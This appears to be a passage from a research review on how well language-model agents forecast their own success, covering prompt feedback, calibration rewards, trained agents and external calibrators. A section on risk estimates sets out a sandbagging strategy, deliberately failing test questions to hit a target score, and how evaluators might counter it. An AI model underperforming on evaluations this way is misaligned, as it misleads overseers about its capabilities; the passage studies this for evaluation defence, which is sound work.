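If a few results can make some models more cautious, an operator could supply those results in advance. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this on question answering in *REHEARSE*. Each model first played a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, giving a confidence with each answer. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a correct answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187.

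The researchers then put a record of all 50 rounds at the start of the prompt for each new question. The record included the model's answers, confidence, scores and running accuracy, along with a label after each round such as "You are currently overconfident." They tested four models on three other sets of questions, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the averages.

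| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With past results | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The full method cut the ECE by 58%, but reasoning alone achieved about four-fifths of that reduction, mostly by raising accuracy. On GSM8K word problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B from 29.8% to 95.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.689 to 0.035. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 99% both with and without reasoning, so the ECE fell because accuracy rose.

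Past results alone lowered the ECE by about 0.03, with or without reasoning. With reasoning, they also slightly lowered the AUROC. As in the contract experiment, experience mostly changed how confident or cautious the models were and did little to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A longer record didn't help much either. In tests with two of the models, ten rounds worked about as well as 50, and on one set of academic questions Llama 3.1 8B had a worse ECE after 100 rounds than after 50 (0.382 against 0.329). Fang and colleagues infer that the record captures a stable tendency of the model. The improvement carried over from questions about misconceptions to arithmetic, which supports their inference.

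The models may have been responding to the label more than to the points. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the scoring rule with a symmetric one, which adds $c - 1/k$ for a correct answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $k$ the number of options. They call the rule strictly proper, but it is not. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

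$$(2q-1)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

which keeps rising with $c$ whenever $q$ is above one half. The best strategy is then to claim the highest confidence allowed. Yet the average ECE under this rule was only 0.011 worse than under the original one. A model that learned from the incentives should have become much more overconfident, while a model that simply read that it was overconfident would have behaved as these did.

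Fang and colleagues measured stated confidence and accuracy, and no decision depended on either.

### Telling a model where it is weak

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, tested whether such information changes what models do. It divides questions into eight areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations, and calls an area weak for a model if the model's accuracy there is below its median. Sixteen models worked on two-part tasks, with each part from a different area. On each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or pass the part on.

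The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak areas that the model answered alone and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions. The first column of figures below covers only the weak areas of all 16 models. The other columns cover all areas for 11 of the models. The last two are calculated from the published shares of parts answered alone and answered correctly.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts answered alone | Correct among those | Profit per 100 parts at $1 stakes |
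|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% | −$25 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% | −$23 |
| Scores and an instruction on how to act | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% | −$19 |
| Outside program decides, using the scores | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% | −$4 |

Showing the models their own scores did not significantly change their failure rate. The instruction reduced it somewhat, and taking the decision away from the model reduced it most. Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of their limits but fail to act on it, and that the remedy is external control.

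The drop in the last row comes partly from how Wang defined the confident failure rate, which counts failures only in weak areas, the same areas where the program takes away parts. In a separate comparison, routing by area brought the rate to exactly zero, while taking away the same number of parts by lowest stated confidence left it at 31.7%. The second rule also takes away parts in strong areas, and the rate doesn't reflect the failures this prevents.

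The other columns allow a fairer comparison. Between the first row and the third, the models declined 13.3 more parts in every hundred and gave 3.6 fewer correct answers. The outside program removed 44.1 parts, and correct answers fell by 11.4. If the models answered the remaining parts in the same way under each condition, they would have got about 27% of the parts they declined right, close to the 26% for the parts the program removed, but they declined too few. Even when the program decided, the models got fewer than half of their remaining parts right, so if a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, they would have done better to answer none.

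Whether passing on a part helps also depends on how often the recipient gets it right. Wang reports that overall success rose from 42.6% to 75.3% with the outside program, assuming that someone solves every part it passes on. In a separate set of 540 such parts, the people and tools that received them were right only 50.2% of the time, and at that rate success rose from 37% to 47%. By the same figures, the program does better than leaving every part to the model as long as the recipient is right more than about 29% of the time.

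About 28% of the requests to the models in this experiment failed, and the failures were not random. Counting missing answers as wrong lowers the reduction in confident failures from 73% to 56%. Language models also wrote the questions, and Wang did not finish checking the answers to the two-part tasks before submitting the paper. A second model flagged 54 of the 297 tasks in the main analysis for review. Wrong answer keys would inflate the failure rate in every condition.

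The evidence that the models could recognize their limits is also weak. Wang relies partly on the "MIRROR gap", the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers. Wang interprets the positive gap for every model as a sign of overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative, and this one doesn't measure confidence. Agreement between five measures of a model's uncertainty, including bets, skipped questions and hedged wording, was also weak, with average correlations from −0.06 to 0.36 in the eight models with enough data.

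Barkan and colleagues found that models act in line with their stated odds, which seems to contradict Wang's conclusion. Both can be true if a model that sees its low score for spatial reasoning still gives itself a 90% chance on a particular spatial question. Its decision to answer alone would then follow from a forecast that ignored the score. Researchers could test this by asking the model for a probability on each part before and after showing it the scores.

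Two other parts of the benchmark gave similar results. In the first, the models received feedback on their answers in one area and then placed bets in that area and in an unrelated one. For most models the bets differed very little, so the feedback had not taught them which area to be careful in. This comparison would not detect a general loss of confidence, like that of the Sonnet models in the contract experiment. In the second, the tasks combined two areas, and every model had a mean confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. This matters for accepting work because most real jobs need several skills.

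### Consequences for risk estimates

Overconfidence also affects how much harm an AI system could do. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that could predict which steps would fail would be more useful to an attacker. Predicting failures would also help an agent that tries to acquire money or other resources when failures are costly.

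The results suggest that poor self-knowledge currently limits such agents, but part of the problem is fairly easy to fix. The Sonnet models became less overconfident and more selective after a handful of failures, and a person with records of a model's past work can raise its threshold for accepting tasks. It is harder to improve a model's ability to distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail. Even with the best threshold in hindsight, GPT-4.1 earned about 10 cents, compared with 50 cents for perfect selection. Risk estimates should therefore not rely on overconfidence to hold an agent back, and should assume that the agent or its user will correct it.

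Deliberate underperformance on tests, or sandbagging, depends much more on the first part. A model that wants to score $X$ on a test without seeing all the questions can answer each question properly with probability $X/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is its forecast for that question, and fail the rest on purpose. If its forecast is the same on every question and its true success rate is $f$, it will score

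$$X \cdot \frac{f}{\hat{p}}$$

An overconfident model needs only the ratio $f/\hat{p}$ to hit its target, even if it can't predict which questions it will get right.

In their earlier post, Barkan and colleagues calculated what would happen if models used their BigCodeBench forecasts in this way, though no model actually sandbagged. They set the target at GPT-4.1's score and assumed that evaluators would suspect any score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested. All the models, including Claude Opus 4, would have scored well below that threshold. The result was the same for a second strategy, in which the model sees the whole test in advance and fails only the questions it considers hardest.

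Each model then had a target of 70% of its own true score, which makes models of different ability easier to compare. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones came closer to their targets, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The shortfall disappears when a model can answer every question, because a forecast of 100% is then correct. Barkan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to include many questions that are too hard for the model, and to give it as little information as possible about its accuracy during the test. They also warn that future models may learn from their training data that language models are overconfident and adjust for it. They expect sandbagging to be very difficult to detect if a person who knows the model's record helps it choose which questions to fail.

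## Training agents to forecast better

Feedback in the prompt made some models more cautious but hardly improved their ability to predict which tasks they would complete. Training changes the model itself and can use thousands of outcomes instead of a handful. Researchers first rewarded models for calibration on single answers, and Hathidara has since applied such rewards to an agent's whole attempts at a task.

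### Rewards for single answers

A pass/fail reward is the same whatever confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer questions. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = Y - (q-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

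$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first $Y$ in the formula removes the incentive to fail deliberately. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average. With $Y$ included, the honest answer averages 0.36 and the deliberate error still scores 0. The penalty also has to stay small. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and with it an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than a deliberate error.

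Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the model with this calibration reward and another with the pass/fail reward, on questions with some of the paragraphs needed for an answer removed. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%), but the ECE was 0.03 with the calibration reward and 0.37 with the pass/fail reward. The pass/fail model's AUROC was 0.50, and its Brier score and ECE both equalled its error rate of 37%, as they would if it stated 100% confidence on every question. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only to 0.34. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model trained for calibration was no longer well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21, but it still did better than the pass/fail model, which had an ECE of 0.46.

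*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools and describes a risk of confidence collapse, where the model's stated confidence becomes uninformative. Under the reward above, right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the model states 0% confidence, so when most training tasks are hard, a model loses little by always stating a low number. To address this, the paper proposes a reward that scores every success above every failure, whatever the stated confidence.

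### Scoring every step against the final outcome

These methods train a model's confidence in its current answer or step. Hathidara instead trained agents to forecast whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agents did household tasks in a simulated text world (ALFWorld), played text-adventure games (TextWorld) and shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop). After choosing each action, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 that the attempt would succeed.

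The training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows in the live environment:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ.
2. Each attempt ends in success ($Y = 1$) or failure ($Y = 0$), and that outcome becomes the label for every step of the attempt.
3. Each step earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence the agent stated at that step.
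4. The training program subtracts the group's success rate from the attempt's outcome and the group's average reward from the step's reward. The sum of the two differences is the step's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the model to make actions and confidences with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Each round covers four tasks and a full run has 120 rounds, which makes 2,880 attempts.

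Suppose an agent succeeds in two of its six attempts at a task. At the first step, it states an 80% chance of success in three attempts and a 20% chance in the other three. Each group of three contains one of the successes.

| Stated confidence | Reward if the attempt succeeds | Reward if it fails | Total advantage of the three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | +0.30 |

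The average reward is 0.66. The outcome part of the advantage cancels within each set of three, leaving only the calibration part. This makes the model more likely to state 20% and less likely to state 80%. The method needs some variation in stated confidence, because if all six attempts had stated the same number, this step would not have shifted the model toward a different one.

The reward is 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages, so the best reply is again the true probability of success $p$. The expected reward for stating $c$ is

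$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

For a task with a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 80% earns 0.48.

The rewards in the live experiments had two further parts. One was a small bonus for writing the number in the right format. The other, a spread term of $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, was there to stop the confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. It also moves the best reply away from $p$, to

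$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

so an agent with a 20% chance of success does best by stating 29%. Some runs replaced the spread term with a dispersion term, which rewards confidences far from the group's average. Every live run trained for calibration included one of the two, so none of them tested the pure rule.

### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained the 7-billion-parameter agent on recordings of its own earlier attempts. For each step in a recording, the model had to produce the next action and a confidence. He had recorded only one attempt per task, so this version could not use multiple attempts at the same task with different outcomes. The table gives AUROCs on held-out recordings.

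| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence after removing step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On ALFWorld and TextWorld, the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. When both were controlled for, the trained confidence still helped predict success, while the untrained confidence's accuracy fell to about chance. The WebShop figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 20 successful steps.

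Part of the improvement came from teaching the model to write a number. When a reply contained no readable confidence, Hathidara recorded it as 50%. In a WebShop test, the untrained model gave a readable number only 8% of the time, so its AUROC had to be near 0.5. On only the steps where it gave one, the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld, so the gains from training are considerably smaller by that comparison.

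How evenly the untrained model spread its probability over possible next words was also a strong baseline, predicting success with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three environments. On ALFWorld, it predicted success better than the trained confidence did.

The form of the calibration reward made little difference to how well models ranked tasks. Six versions on WebShop gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a reward with no calibration term. One of the six was $1 - |c - Y|$, for which the highest expected reward always comes from stating 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true probability. A model trained that way might rank tasks well and still state very badly calibrated probabilities, because AUROC does not measure calibration.

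### Training the live agent

In the live experiments on ALFWorld, Hathidara trained each agent on its own new attempts and tested it on 128 other tasks. As a control, he trained one agent with a reward for format alone. Two of the calibration rewards were "balanced", meaning successes and failures in a group counted equally.

| Training | Attempts that succeed | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC, first step | AUROC, first three steps |
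|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Brier with spread | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Balanced Brier with spread | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.114 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Balanced Brier with dispersion | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.053 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

All four calibration rewards cut the expected calibration error by more than two-thirds without lowering the success rate. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement comes from lower average confidence. During one training run, mean confidence fell steadily from 71% to about 15%.

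The mean confidence and the ECE cover every step of every attempt. A fifth of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but those attempts ended sooner, so only 5.7% of its steps belonged to them. If every failed attempt used all 30 steps allowed, the successful ones averaged about seven steps. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

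Over the first three steps, where long failures cannot dominate the score, the untrained agent scored 0.229, clearly worse than the score of about 0.16 for a constant forecast of 20%. After training, agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than the constant forecast.

The two runs with the spread term still overestimated success by about ten points, probably because of the reward itself. With a true average of 5.7%, the formula for the best reply gives an average of 18%, close to the 16% that both agents stated.

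At the first step, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara switched off the randomness in the untrained agent's replies and tested it on 64 tasks, the agent forecast exactly 50% at the first step of every task. That is 30 points too high on average, but it looks more like a default than optimism, and it gives no information about any particular task. By contrast, the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents made before starting work averaged 64% to 99%.

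### Recognising a hard task or a failing attempt

An AUROC over all steps still reflects task difficulty and position in the run as well as the agent's insight into the particular attempt. On the live ALFWorld tasks, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.82 over whole attempts. The untrained agent's confidence had 0.74, and no trained agent's confidence exceeded 0.82.

Hathidara separated the sources by restricting which steps he compared with one another.

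| Comparison | Source it leaves | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure, first three steps | Mostly difficulty and the attempt | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence of one task with another's, first three steps | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successes and failures at the same task, first three steps | Mostly the attempt | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | The attempt only | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

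The agents became better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but they did not measurably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this within-task comparison (the third row) as his main test before the experiments, and none of the four rewards passed it. The test was weak, though, because only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure, and the direct before-and-after comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks.

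Even the gain in recognising difficulty came mostly from recognising it earlier. If an operator had let the untrained agent take three steps on every task and then kept only the half with the higher confidence, the success rate would have risen from 20% to 36%. After training, the same rule gave 35% to 36%. The untrained agent already sorted tasks well after some feedback, and training brought part of that ability forward to the first step. Training also made high early confidence more reliable. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. At the very top of the scale, however, higher confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance of success, so Hathidara recommends acting on a band of high confidence.

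The training method may explain this. If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success, all six attempts in a group fail about a quarter of the time. In such a group, low confidence earns the higher reward at every step, including the first, so the model learns to state low confidence for tasks of that kind. To learn to recognise a failing attempt, the model needs groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. Even these groups help little at the first step, because all six attempts begin from the same description. An operator could use the trained confidence to decide which tasks to hand over, but it would be a poor basis for stopping one attempt and starting another.

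### A second environment and a larger model

On live TextWorld games, training raised the success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%. It also appeared to improve the agent's ability to forecast which of its attempts at a game would succeed. On tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the AUROC between successes and failures at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, with no gain over whole attempts. Across all eligible games, however, the AUROC over the first three steps went from 0.48 to 0.51, which is still chance level, and the agent trained only on the format scored 0.52. Hathidara could not determine whether the calibration reward or more reliable formatting caused the change.

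In the live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded in 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after. There were too few successes to measure anything about attempts at the same task.

A 14-billion-parameter agent solved more of the ALFWorld tasks (37%) but was just as badly calibrated before training, with an ECE of 0.425. Its mean confidence over the first three steps was 65%, but its success rate for those steps was 29%. Training raised its AUROC from 0.697 to 0.729, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.016 to 0.073, so there may be no real gain. Each live result for both model sizes comes from a single training run, so a repeat could turn out differently.

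### Calibrators that read token probabilities

An operator who cannot retrain an agent can fit a separate model to its past runs. The simplest version is Platt scaling, which rescales one number. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used much more of the trajectory. They recorded the probability the agent's model gave to each token it wrote and computed 48 features from these records. The features describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, how the first and last steps look, and how long the run was. A logistic model then converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the finished run succeeded. It has so few parameters that a few hundred labelled runs are enough to fit it.

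The table compares it with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Calibrator: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.140 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.523 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.213 |
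| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.531 | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.090 |

The calibrator improved ECE most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it improved AUROC least. It had mainly learned that the agent rarely succeeds on that benchmark.

A calibrator applied to new kinds of questions can also rank answers well while its probabilities are too high or too low overall. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, ranked the agent's answers on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to that exam, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. But its ECE was 0.504 against 0.031, because its probabilities reflected a success rate that did not carry over to the exam.

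Zhang, Xiong and Wu hoped to avoid this problem by fitting one general calibrator to seven sets of questions. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The general calibrator had a lower ECE than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), which they present as a step towards a universal reliability layer. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The calibrator fitted to GAIA scored 0.233 and also ranked the runs better.

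Mammen and colleagues also ran this token-probability calibrator on their Bash, SQL and Python tasks, with three models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. On the Python tasks it was 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for their activation probe. In one of the nine settings, a 7-billion-parameter model on Bash tasks, the calibrator had a worse Brier score (0.221) than always forecasting the success rate (0.211).

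These tests used one attempt per task, so they cannot show whether the calibrator recognises a failing attempt or only a hard task. The calibrator also needs token probabilities, which commercial models may not provide.

### Predicting success without asking the agent

If much of what training teaches is which tasks are hard, a forecaster might do as well by studying the tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a method that designers of school and university tests use to measure how hard their questions are. It gives each agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and predicts

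$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

An agent with an ability of 0.5 has a 27% chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 1.5, and an agent with an ability of 2 has a 62% chance at the same task. The formula separates an agent's ability from a task's difficulty. The terminal agents that Suvarna and colleagues studied distinguished poorly between the two when they forecast their own success.

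Ge and colleagues estimated both quantities from published results on four coding benchmarks, then trained a linear model to predict a new task's difficulty from its features. A language model produced the features by grading each task on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. The table gives AUROCs on tasks held out from training.

| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
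|---|---|---|---|
| None, only each agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Also the code, the tests and the correct solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.799 |

The middle row is the fair comparison with a forecast made in advance, because nobody has the correct solution to a new task. On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether agents can make programs faster, the problem statement did not improve on the agents' averages.

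The figures are not directly comparable with the AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on SWE-Bench Pro. Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, so their predictor's score benefits from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.656. If agent ability and task difficulty contribute independently and the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the problem statement alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66. By that rough estimate, a predictor using only the problem statement would do about as well as the agents did with access to the whole repository.

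Task features also let an operator set the level with little data. In simulations on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues estimated the ability of an agent whose model and harness had appeared separately in earlier results. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, the estimate was as accurate as one based on its results on about ten randomly chosen tasks. The method cannot do this for a completely new model or harness, and it cannot identify a failing attempt because it uses no information from the run.

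### From short text tasks to long coding runs

Hathidara's largest agent had 14 billion parameters, and its attempts ended after 30 steps. Outcome training has not been tested on frontier models or on coding tasks that take hours. A frontier model's forecasts already partly reflect task difficulty, so it may have less to gain than a small model that forecasts 50% for every task. It may also be able to report more about its own attempts.

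Developers already produce the labels such an experiment would need. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes GRPO training of Qwen3.5-9B on repository tasks, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update, 80 updates, and up to 80 tool calls per attempt. That makes 10,240 graded attempts, more than three times as many as in one of Hathidara's live runs. Adding a calibration reward would require little more than a few extra tokens at each step for the agent to state its forecast as a number.

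However, common practice in coding training could remove the examples most useful for learning to forecast. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, drops every group of attempts that all passed or all failed, because such a group gives no contrast for learning to solve the task. It also filters out tasks that the model always or never solves before training begins. According to Hathidara, an agent learns to recognise a hopeless task at the first step from groups with a single outcome. A developer who wanted both skills would have to keep those groups for the calibration reward.

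Training on outcomes can teach a separate reviewer to judge long coding runs. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that reads a coding agent's trajectory and gives a verdict on it. The model learned first from examples with written reasoning and then, by reinforcement learning, from a much larger set with only test results. The second stage raised its accuracy from 66% to 78% over 43,445 trajectories, where always giving the more common verdict would have been right 66% of the time. On the smallest of the test set's three parts, the trained reviewer was right 62% of the time, compared with 68% for always giving the more common verdict. The verdicts are estimates about finished work and include no probability, so an operator could not use them to set an acceptance threshold.

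Faulty tests can also make the success labels for coding tasks wrong. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. An agent trained on benchmarks like this would learn to forecast whether its patch passes the tests, even when the tests are wrong. On a task whose tests reject valid solutions, training would reward the agent for giving a correct patch a low probability of success.
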